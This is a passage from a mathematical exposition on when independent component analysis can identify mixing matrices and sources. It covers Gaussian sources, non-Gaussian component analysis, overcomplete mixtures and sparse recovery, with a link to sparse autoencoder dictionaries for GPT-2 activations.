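The non-Gaussian columns of $A$ and $B$ agree up to order and scale by the first equation, and the Gaussian columns span the same subspace by the second. Every orthogonal $R$ is possible within that subspace, because rotated Gaussian sources are still independent. In whitened coordinates, the Gaussian columns are perpendicular unit vectors, and $R$ rotates or reflects them. With $k$ Gaussian sources, $k(k-1)/2$ angles remain unknown.

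The result for the non-Gaussian columns does not need a square matrix. Rao (1969), in *A Decomposition Theorem for Vector Variables with a Linear Structure*, proved that every linear mixture of independent variables is the sum of two independent vectors, one non-Gaussian with a unique linear structure and one Gaussian with a non-unique structure. Kagan, Linnik and Rao gave the theorem in their 1973 book on characterisation problems in statistics. In the form that Wang and Seigal use, it assumes that no two columns of $A$ are proportional and writes the mixture as

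$$x = A_Ns_N + A_Gs_G.$$

The matrix $A_N$ is then unique up to the order and scale of its columns.

The finite differences from the proof of the Darmois–Skitovich theorem also work here. If $As$ and $Br$ have the same distribution, then for small $u$

$$\sum_j\psi_{s_j}(u^{\mathsf T}a_j) = \sum_k\psi_{r_k}(u^{\mathsf T}b_k).$$

Suppose $s_1$ is non-Gaussian and no column of $B$ is proportional to $a_1$. We can then eliminate the other terms one by one with shifts of $u$, each perpendicular to one of the other columns but not to $a_1$. As before, this makes $\psi_{s_1}$ a polynomial and $s_1$ Gaussian, a contradiction. So some column $b_k$ is proportional to $a_1$. Its source $r_k$ can't be Gaussian, since $\psi_{r_k}$ would then be quadratic and $\psi_{s_1}$ would again be a polynomial.

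This argument puts no constraint on the Gaussian columns, and with more sources than dimensions even a single Gaussian column can change.

### Two Laplace and two Gaussian sources

Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be Laplace sources and $s_3$ and $s_4$ Gaussian sources, all with variance one, and let

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Rotating the Gaussian pair by the angle with cosine 0.6 and sine 0.8 replaces the last two columns by

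$$b_3 = 0.6\,a_3 + 0.8\,a_4 = (1.2,\ 0.8,\ 1.2,\ 0.8), \qquad b_4 = -0.8\,a_3 + 0.6\,a_4 = (-1.6,\ 0.6,\ -1.6,\ 0.6).$$

The new matrix gives the same distribution. The original columns $a_3$ and $a_4$ are perpendicular, but the lines along $b_3$ and $b_4$ cross at about 54 degrees. The ambiguity is a rotation only in whitened coordinates. In the original coordinates, it can change both the lengths of the columns and the angle between them.

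Both matrices give the same formulas for the Laplace sources:

$$s_1 = \tfrac12(x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4), \qquad s_2 = \tfrac12(-x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - x_4).$$

Each formula is a row of $A^{-1}$. The row that isolates a Laplace source must be perpendicular to all the other columns of $A$, so it depends on the Gaussian columns only through their span. The values of the Laplace sources are therefore recoverable even though $a_3$ and $a_4$ are not. Subtracting $a_1s_1 + a_2s_2$ from an observation leaves the total Gaussian contribution.

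| Quantity | Does the distribution of $x$ determine it? |
|---|---|
| Columns $a_1$ and $a_2$ | Yes, up to order and sign |
| Values of $s_1$ and $s_2$ | Yes, up to order and sign |
| Number of Gaussian sources | Yes |
| Plane of $a_3$ and $a_4$ | Yes: all vectors of the form $(p, q, p, q)$ |
| Sum $a_3s_3 + a_4s_4$ for each observation | Yes |
| Columns $a_3$ and $a_4$ separately | No, one angle is free |
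| Values of $s_3$ and $s_4$ separately | No, the same angle is free |

Whitening alone would have left six unknown angles in four dimensions, so the non-Gaussian sources settle five of them.

Extra assumptions can identify the individual Gaussian columns. In this example, each Gaussian source reaches only two of the four observed variables, and rotating the Gaussian sources by any angle other than a multiple of 90 degrees makes each one reach all four. Someone who knew that the Gaussian columns contain zeros could therefore find those columns. Ng, Zheng and colleagues develop a general theory that identifies Gaussian sources from second-order statistics by restricting which sources connect to which variables. Identification then depends on the assumed pattern of connections being correct.

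### Repeated runs of ICA

A standard ICA program gives no warning when several sources are Gaussian. If it is set to extract four components, it returns four, each with unit variance and a specific direction. In the example, two of them approximate the Laplace sources, and the other two are an arbitrary pair from the Gaussian plane.

For example, the kurtosis version of FastICA uses the update $q_j \leftarrow \kappa_jq_j^3$, where $\kappa_j = 0$ for a Gaussian source. With exact expectations, the Gaussian coordinates therefore become zero after one iteration, and the algorithm moves towards a Laplace source. Once it has found both Laplace sources, only the Gaussian plane is left, where the update gives the zero vector.

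With real data, the update is never exactly zero. The excess kurtosis of $n$ Gaussian observations has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{24/n}$, or 0.05 for 10,000 observations. FastICA rescales the small update produced by this chance variation to length one and uses it as the next direction. The resulting directions are optimal for that sample, but a new sample from the same distribution would give different ones.

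Himberg and Hyvärinen's *ICASSO* gives two reasons why ICA estimates are unreliable in general. The sample is finite, and the contrast function may have many equally good local minima because real data never follow the model exactly. Aalto University's *Icasso* software package runs the algorithm many times, from different starting points or on bootstrapped data (samples drawn with replacement from the original observations), and clusters the results. Reliable components form tight clusters. For the four-source example, we expect two tight clusters, one for each Laplace source, with the remaining estimates scattered around the Gaussian plane.

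Changing only the starting point is a weak test. In a two-dimensional Gaussian block, the kurtosis of a fixed sample has at most four stationary directions, so reruns on the same data can keep returning the same meaningless pair. Bootstrapping is a better test, and fitting two separate halves of the data is better still, because a bootstrap sample retains some of the chance patterns in the original sample.

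Comparing subspaces as well as single columns also helps. Meinecke, Ziehe and colleagues use resampling to find stable components of one or more dimensions, and a Gaussian block should appear as a stable subspace with unstable axes. Axes can be unstable for other reasons, so one should also check that the projections onto that subspace look Gaussian.

### Looking only for the non-Gaussian subspace

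If the axes of the Gaussian block are arbitrary, there is little point in estimating them. Non-Gaussian component analysis (NGCA) estimates only the subspace that contains the non-Gaussian part of the data. *In Search of Non-Gaussian Components of a High-Dimensional Distribution* (Blanchard, Kawanabe and colleagues, 2006) introduced it as a way to discard uninteresting dimensions, defined as the Gaussian ones. The method allows any number of Gaussian components and allows the non-Gaussian components to depend on one another, but it does not return individual sources.

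Their model writes the density of the data as

$$p(x) = g(Tx)\,\phi_\Gamma(x),$$

where $T$ is an unknown linear map to $m$ dimensions, $g$ is an unknown function and $\phi_\Gamma$ is a Gaussian density with covariance $\Gamma$. Signal plus Gaussian noise has this form if the signal lies in an $m$-dimensional subspace, although noise that overlaps with the signal stays mixed with it. The target is the subspace perpendicular to all vectors that $T$ maps to zero. In the four-source example, $Tx = (s_1, s_2)$ and the target is the span of $(1,1,-1,-1)$ and $(-1,1,1,-1)$, the weights in the formulas for the Laplace sources. It is not the span of $a_1$ and $a_2$, because projecting onto those columns would leave Gaussian sources in the result.

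The method rests on the fact that, in whitened data, every smooth function $h$ (under mild conditions) gives a vector in the target subspace:

$$\beta(h) = E\big[x\,h(x) - \nabla h(x)\big].$$

If $z$ is a standard Gaussian coordinate, independent of the others, then $\beta(h)$ has no component along $z$, because integration by parts gives $E[z\,h] = E[\partial h/\partial z]$. With $h(x) = g(w^{\mathsf T}x)$ for a function $g$ of one variable, the formula for $\beta(h)$ becomes the FastICA update. This surprised Blanchard and colleagues, since FastICA was derived by different reasoning. With $g(y) = y^3$, the four-source example gives $(3q_1^3, 3q_2^3, 0, 0)$ in source coordinates, so two suitable choices of $w$ give vectors that span the Laplace plane.

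In practice the vectors contain sampling error, so the NGCA algorithm computes many of them from different functions. It rescales them to have about the same expected error, which makes the longer vectors more reliable. It then applies PCA to find the $m$ leading directions, where the user must supply $m$. For $n$ observations, the estimation error of the vectors shrinks at the rate $\sqrt{\log n/n}$. A mixed family of functions can pick up super-Gaussian and sub-Gaussian components together, whereas a single measure of non-Gaussianity may favour one kind.

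PCA on the data themselves is no substitute. Risk, Matteson and Ruppert (2015), in *Linear Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Maximum Likelihood*, warn that using it to reduce the dimension before ICA can remove important information. This happens in the four-source example, where the covariance matrix has eigenvalues of about 9.3, 3.1, 1 and 0.5, and the third eigenvector is proportional to $(1,0,-1,0)$. Keeping only two principal components, to match the number of non-Gaussian sources, discards $x_1 - x_3 = s_1 - s_2$. The remaining components contain the Laplace sources only through their sum, so no later step can separate them.

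The target subspace is unique only if the Gaussian part is as large as possible. If we look for a three-dimensional signal in the example, we could take $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ as the signal and $s_4$ as noise, or swap $s_3$ and $s_4$ and get a different subspace. Theis and Kawanabe showed in *Uniqueness of non-gaussian subspace analysis* (2006) that making the Gaussian subspace as large as possible removes this ambiguity. Theis, Kawanabe and Müller gave the full proof for data with finite variance in *Uniqueness of Non-Gaussianity-Based Dimension Reduction* (2011) and showed that the condition is also necessary.

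This can be shown with the matrix $H(u)$ of second derivatives of the log characteristic function. In whitened data, the component along a unit vector $v$ is Gaussian and independent of the orthogonal components exactly when $H(u)v = -v$ at every $u$. (The published proof rewrites this equation to avoid taking logarithms where the characteristic function is zero.) The equation is linear in $v$, so its solutions form a subspace, and the distribution of the data determines that subspace.

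A direction can have a Gaussian marginal distribution and still belong to the signal. If one coordinate is a standard Gaussian $z$ and the other is $(z^2-1)/\sqrt2$, the two are uncorrelated. But they are not independent, because the second is a function of the first, so NGCA must keep both.

Theis and colleagues also propose a way to choose $m$. They run NGCA repeatedly on purely Gaussian data and record the largest eigenvalue each time. They then estimate $m$ as the number of eigenvalues from the observed data that exceed the 95th percentile of these values. On seven kinds of synthetic mixture, with 100 repetitions, the estimate was off by one in 1 percent of runs and never by more. The test data followed the model, so the estimate may be less accurate on real data.

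### The computational cost of the search

Even when the subspace is unique, it can be very hard to find. Theoretical computer scientists study the simplest case, in which $d$-dimensional data are standard Gaussian except along one hidden direction. The source in that direction matches the first $k-1$ moments of a standard Gaussian and differs in the $k$-th. For a Laplace source, $k = 4$. A random direction typically has a squared overlap of about $1/d$ with the hidden one, so the $k$-th cumulant of the data projected onto it is smaller than the source's by a factor of about $d^{k/2}$. In 1,000 dimensions, a typical projection of data with one Laplace source has an excess kurtosis of about three millionths.

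Under mild conditions, a number of samples proportional to $d$ is enough to find the direction, but the general methods that work with so few samples search through exponentially many candidates. A fast method based on the $k$-th moments needs about $d^{k/2}$ samples. For a Laplace source ($k = 4$) in 1,000 dimensions, this means a million samples instead of a thousand, ignoring constants.

There is good evidence that the gap is real. *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues, 2024) proves that a broad family of convex optimisation methods needs either close to $d^{k/2}$ samples or more than polynomial time. *SQ Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis with Weaker Assumptions* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2024) proves near-optimal lower bounds for statistical query algorithms, which ask for averages over the distribution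 rather than using individual samples. It assumes only the matching moments, without a technical condition that earlier work required.

These theorems rule out families of algorithms, not all fast algorithms, and the number of samples needed depends on the family. *PTF Testing Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2025) studies tests that compare a polynomial of the data with a threshold. If the hidden source matches $m$ moments, such tests need about $d^{m/4}$ samples unless the degree of the polynomial grows as a power of $d$. The bounds for statistical queries suggest about $d^{m/2}$. The bound for polynomial tests cannot be raised to that level in general, because for some sources a polynomial of degree about $\log d$ succeeds with roughly $d^{m/4}$ samples.

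Discrete sources are an exception. The three-point source from the previous section matches five Gaussian moments, so the moment method would need about $d^3$ samples. Algorithms based on lattice reduction, which exploit the exact spacing of the source's values, find the source's direction in polynomial time using a number of samples proportional to $d$. But Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues note that these algorithms fail badly when the source contains even a little noise.

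## When there are more sources than dimensions, is the mixing matrix still determined?

If no source is Gaussian, the distribution of the data determines the mixing matrix however many sources there are, as long as no column is a multiple of another. In principle, two microphones are enough to find the columns for a hundred speakers. If one source is Gaussian, its column may be ambiguous. Whether it is depends on the matrix and, for matrices without special structure, mostly on the number of sources.

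### Any number of non-Gaussian sources

In *Identifiability, separability, and uniqueness of linear ICA models*, Eriksson and Koivunen (2004) extended Comon's conditions to a wider class of mixtures, including those with more sources than dimensions. They proved that the mixing matrix is identifiable from non-Gaussian sources exactly when no two of its columns are collinear.

We have to exclude collinear columns, because otherwise the data would not determine the number of sources. If $a_2 = ca_1$, then $a_1s_1 + a_2s_2 = a_1(s_1 + cs_2)$, so one source can replace two. Some sources can also be split. A Cauchy source has the same distribution as the sum of two independent Cauchy sources with half its scale, so we could replace it with as many sources with collinear columns as we like.

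A small example shows why other columns cannot be exchanged. Let $A$ have the columns $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, and suppose that a rival matrix with $(1,2)$ in place of $(1,1)$ gives the same distribution. Write $\psi_j$ for the log characteristic functions of the original sources and $\chi_j$ for those of the rival sources. Then, for small $u_1$ and $u_2$,

$$\psi_1(u_1) + \psi_2(u_2) + \psi_3(u_1+u_2) = \chi_1(u_1) + \chi_2(u_2) + \chi_3(u_1+2u_2).$$

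If the sources have finite variance, we can differentiate once in $u_1$ and once in $u_2$, which eliminates every term that depends on only one of them:

$$\psi_3''(u_1+u_2) = 2\,\chi_3''(u_1+2u_2).$$

The left side depends only on $u_1+u_2$, but $u_1+2u_2$ can vary while that sum is fixed, so both sides must be constant. The third source is then Gaussian, which contradicts the assumption.

The finite-difference argument behind Rao's theorem extends this to all matrices and to sources without a variance, regardless of how $m$ compares with $d$. Every column of $A$ is collinear with a column of $B$ and vice versa, so the two matrices have the same number of columns.

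It does require both descriptions of the data to be free of Gaussian sources. Eriksson (2004), in *Contributions to Theory and Algorithms of Independent Component Analysis and Signal Separation*, gives the example

$$x_1 = s_1 + n_1 + n_2, \qquad x_2 = s_2 + n_1 - n_2,$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are non-Gaussian and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are standard Gaussians. Since $n_1+n_2$ and $n_1-n_2$ are independent, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are themselves two independent non-Gaussian sources. But the same data also fit a model with four sources, in which the two Gaussian columns can point along any perpendicular pair of directions. The theorem selects the first description only because we ruled out Gaussian sources in advance.

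In theory, two sensors are enough for any number of sources, which Eriksson finds striking. He asks what the practical limits are, and expects them to depend on how quickly sums of independent variables approach a Gaussian. An algorithm that uses cumulants of one fixed order is also limited in how many columns of the mixing matrix it can handle, but the full distribution imposes no such limit.

### Identifiable, separable and unique

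With more sources than dimensions, knowing the matrix, the source values and the source distributions become three different things. Eriksson and Koivunen therefore define two more properties of an ICA model besides identifiability:

- The model is *separable* if some matrix $W$ makes the entries of $Wx$ independent, and every such $W$ returns the sources up to order and scale.
- It is *unique* if it is identifiable and the data also determine the distribution of each source, up to shift and scale.

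A model is separable if and only if the columns of $A$ are linearly independent and at most one source is Gaussian. An overcomplete mixture is therefore never separable. Uniqueness is still useful, because someone who knows the matrix and the source distributions can calculate which source values are most probable for a given observation.

An identifiable model need not be unique. In one of Eriksson's examples, the columns are again $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, and the first two sources have the characteristic function $1-|t|$ for $|t| \le 1$ and zero elsewhere. The characteristic function of the data is

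$$\varphi_x(u_1,u_2) = \varphi_1(u_1)\,\varphi_2(u_2)\,\varphi_3(u_1+u_2),$$

which is zero unless $u_1$ and $u_2$ both lie between $-1$ and $1$. The data therefore contain no information about $\varphi_3(t)$ for $|t| > 2$. One possible third source has $\varphi_3(t) = 1-|t|/2$ up to $|t| = 2$ and zero beyond. Another repeats this triangle with period 4. The first source has a continuous density, $\sin^2x/(\pi x^2)$. The second is discrete: it equals zero half of the time and an odd multiple of $\pi/2$ otherwise. No amount of data could tell us which of them is present, although the matrix is the same in both cases.

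Uniqueness can also fail because Gaussian variance moves from one source to another. Take four columns in the plane, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. They satisfy

$$2a_1a_1^{\mathsf T} + 2a_2a_2^{\mathsf T} = a_3a_3^{\mathsf T} + a_4a_4^{\mathsf T},$$

since both sides equal twice the identity matrix. Start with four independent Laplace sources. Adding independent Gaussian noise of variance 2 to each of the first two has exactly the same effect on the data as adding noise of variance 1 to each of the last two. The columns are the same, but the source distributions differ.

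Eriksson and Koivunen rule out both problems by requiring non-Gaussian sources, characteristic functions that are never zero, and linearly independent matrices $a_ja_j^{\mathsf T}$. The last requirement allows at most $d(d+1)/2$ sources. Eriksson also gives a weaker condition for sources with finite variance, which would allow 220 sources in ten dimensions. But the four-column example meets that condition and still has two solutions. His proof scales all sources to variance one, which changes the column lengths differently in the two solutions, so the solutions no longer share a matrix.

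### One Gaussian source

In overcomplete ICA, some, but not all, mixing matrices remain identifiable when one source is Gaussian, although Eriksson remarks that even one Gaussian source is too many. Wang and Seigal (*Bernoulli*, 2026) found the exact condition on the matrix.

The earlier example with the columns $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ shows what can go wrong. If the third source is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ and its rival is Gaussian with variance $\tau^2$, the equation for the second derivatives becomes $\sigma^2 = 2\tau^2$, which is easy to satisfy. Wang and Seigal's counterexample does so with $\sigma^2 = 2$ and $\tau^2 = 1$. Let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be exponential variables and $z_1$ and $z_2$ standard Gaussians, all independent. Then

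$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}y_1\\ y_2-z_1+z_2\\ z_1+z_2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&1&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}y_1+z_1\\ y_2\\ z_2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both sides equal $(y_1+z_1+z_2,\ y_2+2z_2)$. The sources on the right are independent. Those on the left are too, because $z_1+z_2$ and $-z_1+z_2$ are uncorrelated Gaussians. Each side has exactly one Gaussian source, but its column in the mixing matrix is $(1,1)$ on the left and $(1,2)$ on the right.

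The two descriptions distribute the Gaussian variance differently:

| Column | Gaussian variance, first description | Gaussian variance, second description |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ | 0 | 1 |
| $(0,1)$ | 2 | 0 |
| $(1,1)$ | 2 | not a column |
| $(1,2)$ | not a column | 1 |

In both cases the Gaussian parts add up to the covariance matrix $\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&4\end{pmatrix}$. The exchange works because, with $b = (1,2)$,

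$$bb^{\mathsf T} = -a_1a_1^{\mathsf T} + 2a_2a_2^{\mathsf T} + 2a_3a_3^{\mathsf T}.$$

Wang and Seigal's theorem turns this observation into a criterion. They call a matrix identifiable if it can be recovered from *any* independent sources of which at most one is Gaussian. The rival description may not have more columns than $A$ and must have the same number of Gaussian sources. If no two columns of $A$ are collinear, then $A$ is identifiable in this sense if and only if the span of

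$$a_1a_1^{\mathsf T},\ a_2a_2^{\mathsf T},\ \dots,\ a_ma_m^{\mathsf T}$$

contains no matrix $bb^{\mathsf T}$ with real $b$, except those in which $b$ is collinear with a column of $A$.

Rao's theorem determines the non-Gaussian columns, whatever the number of sources, so only the Gaussian column is uncertain. Because a Gaussian has no cumulants above order two, that column affects only the covariance. This is why the condition involves only these second powers of the columns, even though the covariance alone does not determine the mixing matrix in the square case.

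To prove that the condition is sufficient, suppose the last source is a standard Gaussian and a rival description has the column $b$ in place of $a_m$, also with a standard Gaussian source. The other columns agree, and we can scale them to be equal. Comparing the log characteristic functions gives

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m-1}(\psi_j-\chi_j)(u^{\mathsf T}a_j) = \tfrac12(u^{\mathsf T}a_m)^2 - \tfrac12(u^{\mathsf T}b)^2.$$

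The right side is a polynomial, so the finite-difference argument makes each difference $\psi_j - \chi_j$ a polynomial near zero, even if $\psi_j$ and $\chi_j$ have no power series themselves. The terms of degree two then give

$$bb^{\mathsf T} = a_ma_m^{\mathsf T} + \sum_{j=1}^{m-1}\lambda_ja_ja_j^{\mathsf T}$$

for some numbers $\lambda_j$. This puts $bb^{\mathsf T}$ in the span, so by the condition $b$ is collinear with a column of $A$. The only column still available is $a_m$.

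For the converse, suppose the span contains another $bb^{\mathsf T}$. At least one coefficient must be positive, so we can number the columns and scale $b$ to get the same equation. We make the last source a standard Gaussian in both descriptions, and give every other source $j$ the same non-Gaussian part $y_j$ in both. If $\lambda_j$ is positive, we add independent Gaussian noise of variance $\lambda_j$ to source $j$ in the first description, and if it is negative, we add independent Gaussian noise of variance $|\lambda_j|$ to source $j$ in the second. The two mixtures then have the same distribution, as in the counterexample.

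For a square invertible matrix, the criterion recovers Comon's theorem. After a change of basis, the columns are the coordinate vectors, and the span consists of the diagonal matrices. A diagonal matrix of rank one has a single nonzero entry, so it comes from one of the columns.

Some overcomplete matrices also satisfy this condition. Wang and Seigal give an example in four dimensions with six columns: the four coordinate vectors, then $(1,1,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1,1)$. They checked it with computer algebra, but it can also be checked by hand. Every matrix in the span has a zero in its top right corner, so $b_1b_4 = 0$. If $b_4 = 0$, the sixth column's coefficient is zero, and the other entries require $b_1b_2 = b_1b_3 = b_2b_3$. Either these products are zero and $b$ has only one nonzero entry, or $b_1 = b_2 = b_3$ and $b$ is collinear with the fifth column. The case $b_1 = 0$ is symmetric, with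 the sixth column in place of the fifth. So this matrix is still identifiable when one source is Gaussian.

### When the other sources have no Gaussian part

Non-identifiable here means that *some* choice of sources leads to a second matrix, though other choices may not. In the counterexample, replacing $(1,1)$ with $(1,2)$ removes Gaussian variance 2 from the second source, which is possible only because that source contained a Gaussian part.

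Suppose instead that all the non-Gaussian sources are Laplace. If a rival description had a Gaussian column $b$ that was not collinear with $a_m$, we could project the data onto a vector $u$ perpendicular to $a_m$ but not to $b$. In the original description, the projection is a sum of Laplace variables, so its characteristic function decays no faster than a power of $t$. In the rival description, the projection contains an independent Gaussian, so its characteristic function decays at least as fast as $\exp(-ct^2)$ for some positive $c$. These rates are incompatible, so $b$ must be collinear with $a_m$. Therefore, with Laplace sources and one Gaussian source, the distribution determines the matrix for any number of non-collinear columns, even when the matrix fails Wang and Seigal's criterion.

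This requires knowing the exact distribution. The difference lies in the tails of the characteristic function, where estimates from a finite sample are poor. A Laplace source with a little Gaussian noise added would be hard to distinguish from a pure Laplace source.

### How many columns a Gaussian source allows

The number of columns almost determines whether a generic matrix, meaning one outside a set of measure zero, passes the criterion. The symmetric $d \times d$ matrices form a space of dimension $d(d+1)/2$. If the second powers $aa^{\mathsf T}$ of the columns $a$ span an $m$-dimensional subspace, then $bb^{\mathsf T}$ lies in that subspace when $b$ satisfies $d(d+1)/2 - m$ quadratic equations. These equations have $d-1$ unknowns, since the scale of $b$ does not matter.

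For $m \le d(d-1)/2$, there are more equations than unknowns. The columns of $A$ are solutions by construction, and generically there are no others, so $A$ is identifiable.

For $m = d(d-1)/2 + 1$, there are as many equations as unknowns. By Bézout's theorem, a generic system then has $2^{d-1}$ complex solutions. In four dimensions there are eight solutions, seven of which are the columns of the matrix. Non-real solutions come in conjugate pairs, so the eighth must be real, and the matrix is non-identifiable. In six dimensions there are 32 solutions, 16 of which are columns. The other 16 may all be non-real, in which case the matrix is identifiable, or some may be real. Wang and Seigal prove that both happen with positive probability. For $d \geq 4$, an extra real solution must exist when $d$ leaves remainder 0 or 1 on division by 4, and may or may not exist when the remainder is 2 or 3.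 In two and three dimensions, the columns are the only solutions.

With still more columns there are fewer equations than unknowns, and a generic matrix is always non-identifiable.

| Dimensions $d$ | Identifiable up to | Depends on the matrix | Non-identifiable from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 columns | – | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | – | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | – | 7 |
| 5 | 10 | – | 11 |
| 6 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
| 7 | 21 | 22 | 23 |
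| 768 | 294,528 | – | 294,529 |

Wang and Seigal also tested the threshold numerically for six to nine dimensions, with 1,000 runs for each matrix size. Given exact second- and fourth-order cumulants, their algorithm had a low average error below the threshold and a higher one above it.

The last row of the table gives the limit on the number of sources for GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 dimensions. The dictionaries described in the first section have 24,576 directions, about a twelfth of that limit. If activations were a generic ICA mixture with one Gaussian source, the number of features would not prevent the mixing matrix from being identified.

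The upper limit on the number of sources applies only when a source is Gaussian. Otherwise, a mixing matrix with 768 rows could have a million columns and still be identifiable.

The restriction to generic matrices matters more, because special structure can break identifiability even when the number of sources is far below the ceiling. If one column is the sum of two others, the outer products of these three columns with themselves span all symmetric matrices on the plane that contains the columns, so $bb^{\mathsf T}$ is in the span for every $b$ in that plane. Three such columns are enough to make a matrix non-identifiable in any number of dimensions. A random matrix almost never has this structure, but a matrix whose columns are meaningfully related might.

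Special structure can also make a matrix identifiable beyond the generic limit. Wang and Seigal construct an example with eight columns in four dimensions, where the generic limit is six. The second powers of its columns span only seven dimensions, so the equations have eight solutions, as in the seven-column case, and all eight are columns of the matrix.

Checking whether a particular large matrix is identifiable is difficult. Wang and Seigal know of no polynomial-time method, and the numerical approach they consider takes time that grows at least as fast as $2^d$. In 768 dimensions the column count is therefore only a rule of thumb, but one can at least search for collinear columns and for three columns in a plane.

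## If the mixing matrix is known, can the sources themselves be recovered?

Even if we know an overcomplete mixing matrix $A$ exactly, infinitely many source vectors give the same observation. Choosing one requires an assumption about the sources, usually that only a few are active at a time, and the choice can be wrong.

### The null space

The null space of $A$ is the set of vectors $n$ with $An = 0$. Adding such a vector to the sources leaves the observation unchanged, since $A(s+n) = As$. The null space has dimension at least $m-d$, which is 23,808 for a dictionary of 24,576 directions in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small.

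Let $A$ again have the columns $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, and let the observation be $x = (2,2)$. The null space consists of the multiples of $(1,1,-1)$, and the possible source vectors are

$$s = (2-t,\ 2-t,\ t) \quad\text{for any real } t.$$

The observation implies that $s_1 = s_2$ and $s_1 + s_3 = 2$, but it does not determine the value of any single source.

The only sources unaffected by this ambiguity are those whose columns lie outside the span of all the other columns, because every vector in the null space has a zero in those sources' positions. A generic overcomplete matrix has no such columns.

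### What a prior adds

If we also know how the sources are distributed, we can say which solutions are more probable. By Bayes' rule, the posterior density of the sources given the observation is

$$p(s \mid x) \propto p(x \mid s)\,\prod_{j=1}^{m}p_j(s_j).$$

Without noise, the first factor restricts $s$ to the exact solutions. The second factor, the prior, ranks them. For Laplace sources of variance one, $p_j(s_j) \propto \exp(-\sqrt2\,|s_j|)$, so in the example

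$$p(t \mid x) \propto \exp\!\big(-\sqrt2\,(2|2-t| + |t|)\big).$$

The maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate is the solution with the highest posterior density. Under this prior, it minimises the sum of absolute values, known as the L1 norm:

$$\hat s = \arg\min_s \lVert s\rVert_1 \quad\text{subject to } As = x.$$

The sum is $4-t$ between $t=0$ and $t=2$, and it increases as $t$ moves away from that interval on either side. The minimum is therefore at $t=2$, which gives $(0,0,2)$. If the true sources were $(2,2,0)$, this estimate gets all three values wrong, even though the matrix and the prior are both correct.

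The posterior also shows how uncertain the answer is. Its density at $(2,2,0)$ is about 1/17 of its maximum, and the posterior probability that $s_3$ is below 1 is about 16 percent. The posterior mean, which minimises the expected squared error, averages over the possible solutions and has three active sources.

| Estimate for $x = (2,2)$ | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $s_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP, Laplace prior | 0 | 0 | 2 |
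| Posterior mean, Laplace prior | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.60 |
| MAP and posterior mean, Gaussian prior | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |

With Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in each observed dimension, the MAP estimate under the Laplace prior minimises

$$\tfrac12\lVert x - As\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert s\rVert_1, \qquad \lambda = \sqrt2\,\sigma^2.$$

This is also the inference step of sparse coding, which learns the matrix too. The problem is convex, so standard methods can solve it for large dictionaries. The full posterior is much harder to compute because its normalising constant $p(x)$ requires a sum or integral over all source vectors, which is generally intractable for large overcomplete models. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) explain this difficulty in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* and approximate the posterior instead.

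### When the sparsest solution is unique

The observation determines the sources if few enough of them are active. The limit depends on the spark of $A$, the smallest number of columns that are linearly dependent. (David Donoho and Michael Elad coined the name in 2003.) The textbook *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) states that a solution with fewer than $\mathrm{spark}(A)/2$ non-zero entries is the unique sparsest solution. If two different solutions each had fewer than $\mathrm{spark}(A)/2$ non-zero entries, their difference would lie in the null space of $A$ and have fewer than $\mathrm{spark}(A)$ non-zero entries. Fewer than $\mathrm{spark}(A)$ columns would then be dependent, contradicting the definition of spark.

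In the example, no two columns are collinear but all three are dependent, so the spark is 3 and the theorem applies only when at most one source is active. The vector $(2,2,0)$ violates this condition because it has two active sources, while $(0,0,2)$ satisfies it and is the sparsest solution. The observation $(3,2)$ has no unique sparsest solution, since $(3,2,0)$, $(1,0,2)$ and $(0,-1,3)$ all have two active sources.

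The spark is at most $d+1$, which would allow up to 384 active sources in 768 dimensions. But it can be far smaller. If one column is the sum of two others, the spark is at most 3 in any number of dimensions. Computing the spark of a large dictionary is also impractical, because it takes a combinatorial search over sets of columns, as *Sparsity-Aware Learning and Compressed Sensing* (2012) points out.

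The theorem covers the worst case. *Spark Level Sparsity and the $\ell_1$ Tail Minimization* (2016) shows that if every set of $d$ columns is linearly independent, almost every source vector with fewer than $d$ non-zero entries is still the unique sparsest solution. The exceptions are coincidences, such as when the contributions of two active sources in three dimensions add up to a vector that two other columns can also produce.

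Uniqueness does not guarantee that minimising the L1 norm finds the sparsest solution. Suppose the third column were $(0.4,0.4)$ instead of $(1,1)$. The spark would still be 3, and the sparsest solution for $x = (2,2)$ would be $(0,0,5)$, but $(2,2,0)$ would have a smaller L1 norm, 4 rather than 5. The usual guarantee for L1 methods assumes the restricted isometry property, which requires $A$ to approximately preserve the length of every sufficiently sparse vector. Random Gaussian matrices have this property with high probability once $d$ exceeds a constant times $k\log(m/k)$, where $k$ is the number of active sources.

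### Why a one-layer encoder falls short

Iterative methods solve a new optimisation problem for every observation. A sparse autoencoder instead learns one function, the encoder, and applies it to every input. This is called amortised inference, because the cost of training is spread over all later inputs. The usual encoder is a linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity,

$$\hat s = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b),$$

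where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. The amortisation gap is the difference between the best codes such an encoder can produce and the optimal sparse codes.

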